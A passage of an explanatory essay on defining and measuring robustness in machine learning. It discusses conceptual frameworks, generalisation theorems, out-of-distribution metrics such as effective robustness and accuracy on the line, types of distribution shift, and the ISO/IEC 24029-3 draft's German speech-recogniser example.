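The verdict alone still leaves out too much, because drops of 3.1 points and 30 points both count as "not robust". Reporting the largest drop in the domain, here 6 points, would be better. That number is also the smallest tolerance at which the classifier would pass, so readers can apply their own limit.

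A verdict can also hide sampling error. If the hospital tests 1,000 separate patients on each scanner, the 2-point drop on scanner B is compatible with a true change anywhere from a gain of about half a point to a drop of about 4.5 points, so nobody can be confident that it is within tolerance. With 10,000 patients per scanner, the range narrows to a drop of between about 1.2 and 2.8 points.

Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the pass mark. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests whether language models still reach the right answer after researchers tamper with their written reasoning. The researchers sampled eight continuations from each altered point and defined three standards, which required at least one correct answer, at least five, or all eight. A model that is right 70% of the time, independently on each continuation, would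 meet the loosest standard almost every time, the majority standard about 81% of the time and the strictest about 6% of the time. The researchers concentrated on the majority standard because chance errors affect it less, and concluded that all nine models were robust to all seven interventions. For someone who runs a model only once, its accuracy on a single continuation, 70% in this example, would matter more.

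### Does robustness presuppose generalisation?

Freiesleben and Grote argue that generalisation to new data from the same distribution is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The second half is easy to accept. The classifier's 92% on held-out X-rays from the old scanner gives no warning of the 86% on scanner C. Generalisation in this sense describes a fixed environment, whereas robustness is about what happens when the environment changes. (They also reject out-of-distribution generalisation as a replacement, mainly because it leaves the new distribution and the acceptable drop unspecified.)

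"Necessary" is harder to defend, because the formula only compares the target with its own reference value and doesn't require the target to be good. A second classifier might be 80% accurate on the old scanner and 79%, 79% and 78% accurate on scanners A, B and C. It would be robust within 3 points and the first classifier would not, even though the first is more accurate on every scanner.

Freiesleben and Grote also make a weaker claim, that analysing a model's robustness is only meaningful once the model generalises well enough. This version seems right. It makes generalisation a condition for analysing robustness without changing the definition of robustness. Anyone who uses robustness to choose between systems should also set a minimum accuracy, or they may pick the worse system.

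### Extrapolation and uncertainty estimates

Extrapolation means making predictions for inputs outside the range of the training data, as when a classifier trained on adults under 70 is used on a 90-year-old patient. Researchers disagree about where that range ends for complicated data such as images. Freiesleben and Grote find it clearer to distinguish extrapolation by what stays fixed. The inputs are new, but the relationship between input and correct answer, written P(Y | X), has to stay the same.

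Robustness also covers cases in which that relationship changes, so extrapolation is at most one part of it. In 2020, a dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less typical of it. A program that diagnosed COVID-19 from symptoms would still have received reports of dry coughs, but they would have been weaker evidence of the disease.

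Uncertainty estimates differ from robustness in how they treat unlikely events. They weight each scenario by its probability, while the robustness formula gives every scenario in the domain the same standing. Suppose 60% of the hospital's X-rays will come from scanner A, 39% from scanner B and 1% from scanner C. The expected drop in accuracy is

0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 2 + 0.01 × 6 = 1.44 points

This is less than half the tolerance, but the classifier is still not robust. Whether the average is good enough depends on which patients make up the 1%. If scanner C is the only one on the children's ward, the same group of patients bears the whole 6-point loss.

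The probabilities may also be unavailable. Freiesleben and Grote point out that nobody can sensibly assign them to many of the changes that matter most for a model's overall performance, such as future shifts in its data. They find uncertainty estimates more useful for single predictions. A doctor, for example, can give less weight to an answer that the model marks as doubtful.

### "Robustness of what" and "robustness to what"

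*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea but aims for something testers can apply, as part of a proposal for more specific standards under the EU AI Act. Its two questions are "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

Their answer to "of what" is always performance, which is narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's target. The tester still has to choose a measure of performance, based on which errors do the most harm. A filter that picks videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A system that looks for shoplifters may be allowed some false alarms if it catches most thefts. A tester who measured only the video filter's overall accuracy could miss an increase in harmful videos getting through if the filter also blocked fewer harmless ones.

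Three "contextual drivers" help to answer the question "robust to what?" The first is the use case, which covers the task, the sector and the conditions of use. The second is the data, because blur and bad weather affect images, while typing errors and changes of style affect text. The third is the model, because architectures and training settings differ in what they are sensitive to.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies to show how much context matters. Both used the same broad type of image network to detect disease, and both compared the AUC before and after a change. In the first, the network was used to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides, and the researchers altered the images to fool it, using six methods of attack. In the second, the network was used to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and the researchers trained it on patients from a hospital in Shenzhen, China,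 and tested it on American patients. A good result in one study would not be evidence of robustness to the change tested in the other.

Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to the settings: tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the X-ray network has to work on new populations. That may be only part of the explanation, because a tissue classifier will also have to work on slides from unfamiliar laboratories, and researchers tend to test what interests them. In the tuberculosis comparison, the Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, but the American set was labelled for features associated with the disease, so a lower AUC could come from differences in the patients or in the labels.

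The two questions are easier to remember than the four parts, but they omit more. The claim "robust in AUC to a change of hospital" answers both, and a reader still doesn't know which hospitals it covers or how large a drop in AUC it allows. Although Tamponi and colleagues do want testers to set thresholds that suit the context, the four-part version is better for checking somebody else's claim because it makes a missing domain or tolerance obvious.

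### A theorem that seems to disagree

Xu and Mannor (2010) proved in *Robustness and Generalization* that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". This appears to contradict Freiesleben and Grote, who deny that robustness reduces to generalisation.

The theorem is about a learning algorithm A, which takes a training set s and produces a program Aₛ. The loss l(Aₛ, z) is the penalty for the program's answer on case z, for example 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

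Xu and Mannor begin with a stronger property. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if one can divide all possible cases into K groups, fixed in advance, so that the loss on a training case and the loss on any other case in its group never differ by more than ε. Put simply, a patient who resembles a training patient gets a similar loss. If the n training cases are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

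|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

where M is the largest possible loss. With 100 groups, 100,000 training images, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.038. The error rate on new patients would then be within 3.8 percentage points, plus ε, of the error rate in training.

This strong property is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation, and it is very demanding. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) shows that the bound can be useless even for the best possible classifier. Suppose one group contains two almost identical X-rays, one from a patient with pneumonia and one from a patient without. Any classifier that gives both the same answer is right once and wrong once, so the losses differ by 1. Because ε must cover the worst group, it becomes 1, and the bound allows an error rate above 100%. Than and colleagues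 replace the worst group with an average over the groups, weighted by how many training cases each contains. Two of their new bounds were often informative for real image networks.

The equivalence needs only weak robustness. Write L(Aₛ, t) for the program's average loss on a set of cases t. The algorithm is weakly robust if there are collections Dₙ of possible test sets of size n, which between them cover almost every test set one could draw as n grows, such that

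lim sup max over t in Dₙ of [L(Aₛ, t) − L(Aₛ, s)] ≤ 0

This means that, as the data grow, the loss on a fresh test set almost never exceeds the training loss by any fixed margin. For Xu and Mannor, an algorithm "generalises" if, in the limit, the expected loss on one new case does not exceed the training loss. The two conditions are nearly equivalent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss on a large test set is almost always near the expected loss on a new case, so if one stays below the training loss plus a small margin, the other does too.

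The theorem and the philosophers' claim are compatible because they concern different changes. Xu and Mannor draw their fresh cases from the same distribution as the training cases. In the four-part scheme, the target is average loss, the modifier is the sample of patients, the domain is nearly every sample from that distribution, and the tolerance shrinks to zero. Scanner C is outside the domain, so an algorithm could meet Xu and Mannor's condition and still produce a classifier that falls from 92% to 86% there. Xu and Mannor only conjecture that a similar bound, with an extra term for the size of the difference, holds when the training and test distributions differ slightly.

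Freiesleben and Grote's scheme can include this case, and they discuss models whose performance changes with the sample although the distribution stays the same. The theorem therefore equates generalisation with one kind of robustness, and Freiesleben and Grote claim that there are others.

"Generalises" also has two meanings here. For Freiesleben and Grote, it means a low error rate on new cases. For Xu and Mannor, it means an error rate on new cases that is no higher than in training. By that definition, a program that tosses a coin generalises perfectly, because it is wrong half the time in training and half the time on new cases. Tocchetti and colleagues found both meanings in the literature on robustness.

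### An older sense from statistics

Statisticians used "robust" long before machine learning researchers did. Suppose five patients wait 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 minutes for an X-ray. The mean and the median are both 6. If a clerk types 800 instead of 8, the mean jumps to 164.4 but the median stays at 6. Robust statistics is the study of methods that, like the median, still work well when the data contain errors or break the method's assumptions. Even in statistics, the word has no single meaning. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that a statistical method rests on several assumptions, and that there is a different type of robustness for each assumption that might fail.

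The clerk's error is in the data before the analyst starts work, whereas the new scanner arrives after the developers have finished. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that this difference in timing leads to opposite strategies. In robust statistics, the analyst tries to undo past contamination, and so can be optimistic and look for a plausible clean version of the data that the model fits well. In distributionally robust optimisation, the analyst prepares for future shifts by considering a set of distributions close to the training data and choosing the model whose worst expected loss across that set is smallest.

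Suppose a training set contains twenty odd-looking X-rays on which the classifier does badly. A method from robust statistics might give them less weight, as probable mistakes, while distributionally robust optimisation might give them more, in case future patients' X-rays look similar.

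## Can robustness be measured as out-of-distribution performance?

Machine-learning researchers usually measure robustness by testing a model on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a distribution other than a named reference distribution. The reference is normally the distribution the model learned from, and researchers disagree about how far the new data must differ from it. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is performance and the modifier is the distribution of the test data.

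Each model has a baseline accuracy, measured on held-out data from the reference distribution, and a shifted accuracy, measured on the OOD data. Researchers calculate several scores from these results, and a model can rank first on one and last on another.

### Three classifiers and three winners

Suppose a clinic is choosing between three X-ray classifiers, all trained on one large hospital's archive. Testers run them on X-rays of held-out patients from that archive and then on X-rays of patients from elsewhere.

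| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Shifted accuracy | **75%** | 74% | 59% |
| Performance drop (baseline minus shifted) | 20 points | 6 points | **1 point** |
| Ratio (shifted divided by baseline) | 0.79 | 0.93 | **0.98** |
| Shifted accuracy expected from the baseline | 76% | 67% | 55% |
| Effective robustness (shifted minus expected) | −1 | **+7** | +4 |

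Of these measures, accuracy on the shifted data is closest to what the clinic would get, and A scores highest on it. But that may be because A is better at reading X-rays in general, since its accuracy drops 20 points under the shift and is still slightly higher.

The drop and the ratio remove that advantage, and C then scores best, partly because its accuracy was so low to begin with. Some researchers accept this result. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, call robustness "orthogonal to performance" and count a model that does very poorly in both settings as robust. The definition is consistent, but a clinic that bought C because of it would get 41 patients in 100 wrong instead of 25. The drop and the ratio can also rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 84% has a larger drop than one that falls from 50% to 45%,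 but a better ratio (0.93 against 0.90).

All of these scores are averages over the shifted patients. Suppose half of those patients come from a city hospital, where A is right 90% of the time and B 76%, and half from a rural one, where A is right 60% of the time and B 72%. The averages are still 75% and 74%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model is least accurate, is 60% for A and 72% for B. Researchers often define a group by the correct answer and the environment together, for example "pneumonia patients at the rural hospital". *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) defines groups this way on three image benchmarks and reports both worst-group and average accuracy.

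Worst-group accuracy is hard to estimate because the worst group is often small. With 39 pneumonia cases, as in the Indiana X-rays, an observed accuracy of 80% is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. The lowest of several such estimates also tends to be lower than the true minimum.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, treat baseline accuracy as a confounder. They plot ordinary models, built with no special technique for robustness, by baseline and shifted accuracy, and fit a line through them. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy on that line for a baseline accuracy of x, the effective robustness of a model f is

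ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is baseline accuracy and acc₂ is shifted accuracy. In the example, β(x) = 0.6x + 19, so an ordinary model with B's baseline would reach 0.6 × 80 + 19 = 67%, and B beats that by 7 points.

An ordinary model, one on the line, loses x − (0.6x + 19) = 0.4x − 19 points, which is 19 points at a baseline of 95% but only 5 at 60%. C's 1-point drop is therefore 4 points smaller than usual for a model with its baseline.

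A technique can improve ρ and still not be worth using, because it can lower accuracy on the shifted data. Suppose developers had made B by retraining A with a method meant to increase robustness. Effective robustness would have risen from −1 to +7, but accuracy at the new hospitals would have fallen from 75% to 74%. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the shifted accuracy with the technique minus the shifted accuracy without it, and want both measures to be positive. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But the attack-resistant versions of one standard network, ResNet-50, had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version.

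Real fits are rarely straight lines on raw percentages, because accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%. Taori and colleagues first rescaled both axes with the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Others use the probit, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which spaces 50%, 84% and 98% evenly.

Effective robustness also depends on which "ordinary" models testers use to fit the line. If they used other models and got 0.8x + 6, B would score +4 and C +5, so C would overtake B although neither classifier had changed. Anyone who reports effective robustness should say which models the line came from.

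### The remade test sets

The lines first drew attention in a 2019 experiment with remade ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. Researchers had been comparing models on the original images for almost ten years, and the experiment tested whether they might have tuned the models to those particular images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took pictures from the original sources, restricted the ImageNet ones to a similar upload period, and copied the original labelling instructions. Two of the researchers stood in for the students who had labelled CIFAR-10.

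Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The team considered three explanations: bad luck in sampling, tuning to the old test images, and a real difference between the old and new distributions. Sampling error could account for about one point on ImageNet. Tuning should have hurt the newest models most, because they came after the most rounds of it, but the newest models lost least. The fitted lines were

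CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while that of one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. This left a difference between the test sets' distributions as the remaining explanation for the drops. When the team built a version of the ImageNet test set from only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original ImageNet accuracies.

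A small difference in how people select pictures can therefore lower a model's score by more than ten points, and some of that loss may be an artefact of the selection. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, who found statistical biases in how the new ImageNet set was built and put the drop at 3.6% after correcting for them. A performance drop depends on both test sets as well as the model, so an error in either set changes it.

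### Do gains carry over between kinds of shift?

Testing robustness would take much less work if artificial shifts could replace natural ones. Software can add fog or noise to a million labelled photographs in an afternoon, whereas testing on a natural shift requires collecting and labelling new photographs.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and compared each model's effective robustness on artificial shifts with its effective robustness on the remade ImageNet set. Among models with some special training, the correlation was 0.24 for simulated corruptions such as blur and snow, and −0.05 for deliberate attacks. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best such model cut the accuracy drop on the remade set from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but a network trained on 300 million images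 had slightly negative effective robustness.

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the conclusion with four new datasets. The first contained 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The second contained 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. The third used Google StreetView images of shopfronts, and the fourth used pictures of clothing at different sizes and angles.

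On the blurry photographs, every technique that helped with simulated corruptions also helped with the real ones. A standard network's error rate was 63.9% on the renditions and 7.9% on ordinary pictures of the same objects. Artificial changes to its training images were enough to produce a large gain in effective robustness. Training it on copies distorted by two methods together cut the error on renditions to 53.2% and left the ordinary error almost unchanged at 8.0%.

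The shopfront results are evidence against a general method for improving robustness. The standard network's error rate was 27.2% on new North American images from the same year and camera system, 28.6% on images from an older camera, and 27.7% and 28.3% on images from two earlier years. On images from France it was 56.7%, and the best of the distortion methods reduced it only to 55.4%. None of the techniques helped much with the clothing images either.

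The same experiments produced a real classifier like C. The network trained against attacks had the smallest gap in error rate between ordinary pictures and renditions, 43.5 points compared with 56.0 for the standard network. It also had the highest error rate of any method on both sets, 25.1% on ordinary pictures and 68.6% on renditions.

These two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues found weak correlations for ordinary photographs gathered a second time, while Hendrycks and colleagues found gains for changes in texture and blur, which are close to what the distortions alter. Taori and colleagues also credit the combined distortions with +11.2 points of effective robustness on the renditions. So a technique can make a model robust to one shift and do nothing for another, and a robustness score averaged over many shifts mostly reflects which ones the testers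 included.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how widely the straight lines occur. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted baseline against shifted accuracy on probit axes. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the remade ImageNet set. It accounted for 98.4% on satellite images from later years, where each model was scored by its accuracy in the world region where it did worst. More training data from the same distribution, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it.

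They also proved that such a line has to appear in a simple case. Picture two classes of data as two clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. The shift multiplies the centre by α and the spread by γ, and pushes the centre a distance β in a random direction. (This β is a number and has nothing to do with the fitted line above.) For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary chosen without knowledge of the shift, with probability at least 1 − δ,

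|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(baseline accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. In many dimensions, a random push is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on, so it hardly matters and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. What remains is a straight line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with a baseline of 95% falls to about 87.5%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%.

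The theorem also implies that the line should fail when an attacker knows the models, because the attacker will not shift the data in a random direction. It may also fail for a model pretrained on other data, which could already have learned something about the shift and end up above the line. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so a wildlife classifier's effective robustness depends on which line the tester uses.

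Where baseline and OOD accuracy are tightly correlated, an OOD test adds little to the ranking of models, because the model with the best baseline accuracy will nearly always have the best OOD accuracy too. The test still measures how much accuracy is lost. But the correlation disappeared on the study's medical dataset, which consists of tissue slides that may contain breast cancer. Among models with a baseline accuracy of 95%, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so a hospital could not have used baseline accuracy to choose between them.

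### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut in place

Lines with a positive slope are puzzling if models rely on shortcuts. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass under them should gain accuracy where cows stand on grass and lose it where they don't. The pneumonia networks that relied on the hospital shortcut behaved this way.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the problem lies in the benchmarks for domain generalisation, the study of how to train models on data from several sources so that they work on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had found that careful ordinary training matched the specialised methods on seven such datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on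 a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line vanishes when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so they judge those datasets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. They suggest looking for naturally occurring events, such as a pandemic, that break old patterns in the data.

ColoredMNIST is a toy benchmark of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three versions of it. In two, the colour mostly agrees with the label, and in the third the relationship is reversed. Standard algorithms do well on the first two and badly on the third. A tester who trained models on one of the first two versions and tested them only on the other would conclude that they were robust.

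The criticism is about validity. Satellite images from later years are a good test of a model's accuracy on such images, whether or not the results fall on a line, but a bad test of whether the model has avoided learning shortcuts.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging can produce the lines, so they don't establish that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Suppose model X has the higher baseline accuracy and scores 90% on one half of the shifted images and 50% on the other, while model Y scores 60% on both. X scores higher overall, 70% to 60%, but lower on half the images. Using a search method, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of a standard OOD test set, on which higher baseline accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Anyone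 who searches for images that better models get wrong will find some by chance, so the result depends on the subsets having a recognisable theme, which a tester can then look for in fresh data.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label errors combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make baseline and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. Hospital data often have both problems. Another difficulty is that the test data may not be new to large pretrained models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the sources within standard benchmarks were poorly separated, and that CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, did well on them without further training. The paper suggests contamination of the pretraining data as a possible reason.

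### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

All the scores so far are based on accuracy. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, reject accuracy as a measure of robustness, arguing that it measures task performance and that nobody has given a theoretical justification for using it this way. They propose posterior agreement, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers before and after a shift.

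This can work without knowing the correct answer. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumonia and a 0.1 probability of no pneumonia. If it gives a blurred copy the same probabilities, multiplying the matching pairs and adding the products gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the probability of pneumonia falls to 0.6 on the copy, the sum is 0.58, and if it falls to 0.1, the sum is 0.18. At a threshold of 0.5, the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would not change accuracy, because the classifier would still predict pneumonia. Posterior agreement builds on sums of this kind.

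Carvalho and colleagues tested the measure on deliberate attacks and domain generalisation, and report that it distinguished between models more finely than accuracy-based scores did. It also needs no labels, which would help a hospital with thousands of new X-rays and no radiologist free to read them.

A classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" with full confidence gets a perfect posterior agreement score, so this measure, like the performance drop, needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy requirement. Posterior agreement was developed for covariate shifts, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not. When the meaning of a symptom changes, as it did with COVID-19, a model that keeps giving its old answers is making a mistake. Finer separation between models is also useful only if the differences predict something users care about, such as errors at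 the next hospital.

### Should OOD performance define robustness?

The best argument for the OOD definition is that it measures what users need to know. A clinic wants to know how often the classifier will be right on its own patients, and a test on similar patients measures that directly. The statistics are no harder than for an in-distribution test, as long as the labelled test cases are random draws from the new distribution. Testers also don't need a theory of what might go wrong, because X-rays from another hospital reflect that hospital's peculiarities, including those nobody would have thought to put on a list of perturbations.

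Freiesleben and Grote's first objection is that "generalises out of distribution" has no stated conditions for success. It leaves open what the new distribution is, how large a drop is acceptable, and whether the model must also do well on its original distribution. This is a fair complaint about how people use the phrase, but the problem is easy to fix. "At least 90% accurate on held-out patients, and no more than 3 points worse at any of these five hospitals" specifies all three, though deciding where a standard should set such a limit is harder. This claim also fits their own definition, with accuracy as the target and the five hospitals as the domain.

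Their next objection is that OOD generalisation covers only performance, while people also want other things to stay stable. They mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer and can change a great deal when somebody adds a little noise. An accuracy score does not measure this change, which would mislead a radiologist who uses the map to check the answer. It is reasonable to use OOD performance as a measure of one kind of robustness, because a narrow term is easier to test and developers can still report the stability of explanations separately. But robustness should not be defined as OOD performance, because a system could then be called "robust" even if nobody had tested its explanations.

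The last objection is that OOD generalisation is not a causal idea. A low score at a new hospital shows that something went wrong, but to fix it, an engineer has to know whether the scanner, the patients or the labels were responsible. A buyer can often ignore the cause of a 75% accuracy until the hospital replaces its scanner, which could change the accuracy.

Testers can also design OOD tests that help identify causes. In the StreetView experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues changed one factor at a time (camera, year or country) and matched the other two to the training data. The results point clearly to the country. They don't show which feature of French streets doubles the error rate, because architecture and shopfront design both differ from North America's. Finding out would take a test that varies one while holding the other fixed.

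## What counts as out-of-distribution?

Testers have to decide which data count as out-of-distribution (OOD) before they can calculate an OOD score. Two distributions can differ in several ways, and people also use "OOD" for data outside the training data's range or outside the task the developers intended.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let X be an input and Y its correct answer. Their joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

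P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The main kinds of shift differ in which factors change between a reference distribution P₁ and a new distribution P₂.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the correct answer does not:

P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X) and P₁(Y | X) = P₂(Y | X)

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) create such shifts using chest X-rays from two scanners. When they raise one scanner's share of the images, the classifier receives a different mix, but any given image is assumed to be as likely to show pneumonia as before.

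In a label shift, the correct answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same:

P₁(Y) ≠ P₂(Y) and P₁(X | Y) = P₂(X | Y)

Suppose pneumonia falls from 10% of patients in winter to 1% in summer, and the classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both seasons. Among 1,000 winter patients, it flags 90 sick and 90 healthy people, so half of the flagged patients have pneumonia. Among 1,000 summer patients, it flags 9 sick and 99 healthy people, so only about 8% of the flagged patients have it.

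Concept shift is a change in what the inputs mean. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines it by a change in both conditional distributions:

P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₂(Y | X) and P₁(X | Y) ≠ P₂(X | Y)

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of research on language processing, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A program trained on software reviews would misread the phrase in mascara reviews, although the words are identical.

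The names are less settled than the formulas. The same review uses "label shift" for what most others call concept shift. Roschewitz and colleagues define prevalence shift, another name for label shift, as a change in P(Y) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. Under that definition, P(Y) can change only if P(X) does, so every prevalence shift would be a covariate shift. But they resample patients by diagnosis in their experiments, which fits the usual definition.

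An engineer needs to know which kind of shift has occurred because the remedies differ. Recalibrating a model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, whereas a new scanner may require adjusting the images or retraining the model. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence can do serious harm if the real cause is a covariate shift.

### Distribution, range and intended domain

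Data can be outside the training distribution simply because familiar cases occur at different rates than in training. An input is outside the training data's range only if it is of a kind that training did not cover. The mathematical version of this range is the support, the set of inputs that have some chance of appearing in training. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a learner can see infinitely many different inputs and still never see the ones a test depends on, if those inputs are outside the support.

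The intended domain is the range of inputs and conditions the developer says the system is for. It can be wider or narrower than the training data. Suppose a speech recogniser is for German as spoken in Germany. Its training recordings have equal numbers of men and women, lack one regional accent, and include a few Austrians by mistake.

| Recordings in use | Same distribution as training? | Inside the training range? | Inside the intended domain? |
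|---|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of German speakers, but 80% men | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speakers with the missing German accent | No | No | Yes |
| Austrians like those in the training data | No | Yes | No |

One can judge whether a single recording is inside the range or the domain, but a change in the mix of men and women exists only across a collection of recordings, each of which may be ordinary.

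Engineers who work on automated driving call the intended domain the operational design domain and describe it by conditions such as weather, road features and traffic, whereas the car's cameras supply pixels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the domain and the camera input as conceptually different distributions, so someone has to work out which images correspond to "light rain on a motorway". An input inside both the domain and the training data can still be a problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in a few training images but that the model never learns.

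*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" (OOD) a misnomer for many applications. Its example is a system that recognises runways from the air. Images are too complicated to compare each one with the exact training distribution, and no training set can cover every feasible picture of a runway. The paper therefore proposes defining the term by how the model performs on an input. This definition suits an alarm, since a pilot wants a warning when the model is likely to be wrong. But it can't be used to define robustness, because no model could be robust to OOD inputs if "OOD" meant "inputs on which the model does badly".

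### The draft standard's German speech recogniser

The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on neural networks, distinguishes in-domain robustness from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions that can occur inside the intended domain, including outliers and rare events, while OOD robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it.

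The draft's main example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Distant voices in the background, a cheap microphone and a corrupted audio file are in-domain. So are technical terms borrowed from English, because they are unusual but part of the language. Austrian German is out-of-distribution because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. By testing the recogniser on Austrians, a developer can give users an idea of what to expect without promising that it works for Austrian German.

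This division depends on what the developer declares. If the developer had declared the domain as German in general, Austrian German would be in-domain, even though the recogniser would perform the same on it.

The draft also counts a changed mix of speakers as OOD. In its example, the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, but in another setting 80% of speakers are men. The draft gives no accuracies, so we assume the recogniser is right on 90% of recordings of men and 80% of recordings of women.

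| Men | Women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 80 = 82% |

The recogniser treats every recording exactly as before, and only the proportions of the groups change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this type of change as sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups. The performance drop in the mostly female setting is the 10-point gap between men and women multiplied by the increase in the share of women, or 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the recogniser would fail in that setting and pass in the mostly male one. A tester could have predicted both results without collecting any OOD data.

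A call centre whose customers are mostly women needs to know that it will get 82% rather than 85%. But the drop comes from a gap between men and women that already existed when the mix was equal. The draft treats comparing performance across parts of the domain as performance analysis, which it distinguishes from robustness. The same gap therefore counts as performance when testers score men and women separately, but as robustness when the proportions change.

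The draft defines a domain as a region among all possible inputs, selected by meaningful criteria. A woman from Hamburg is inside that region whether women make up 20% or 80% of callers, so the example is out-of-distribution only if the domain also includes how often each kind of speaker occurs.

The draft adds to the confusion by placing "distribution-shift robustness", the ability to generalise to data from a distribution that differs from the training data's, under the heading of in-domain robustness. Its examples include real-world changes in the deployment environment. A new mix of callers is such a change, so one part of the draft classes it as OOD and another puts it under in-domain robustness.

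The two passages could sensibly be reconciled by measuring distribution shift from the training data and OOD from the intended domain. If 90% of the training speakers were men but the intended domain had equal numbers of men and women, moving from training to normal use would be a distribution shift inside the domain. The draft doesn't make this distinction, and its reference to changes in the deployment environment doesn't fit it well.

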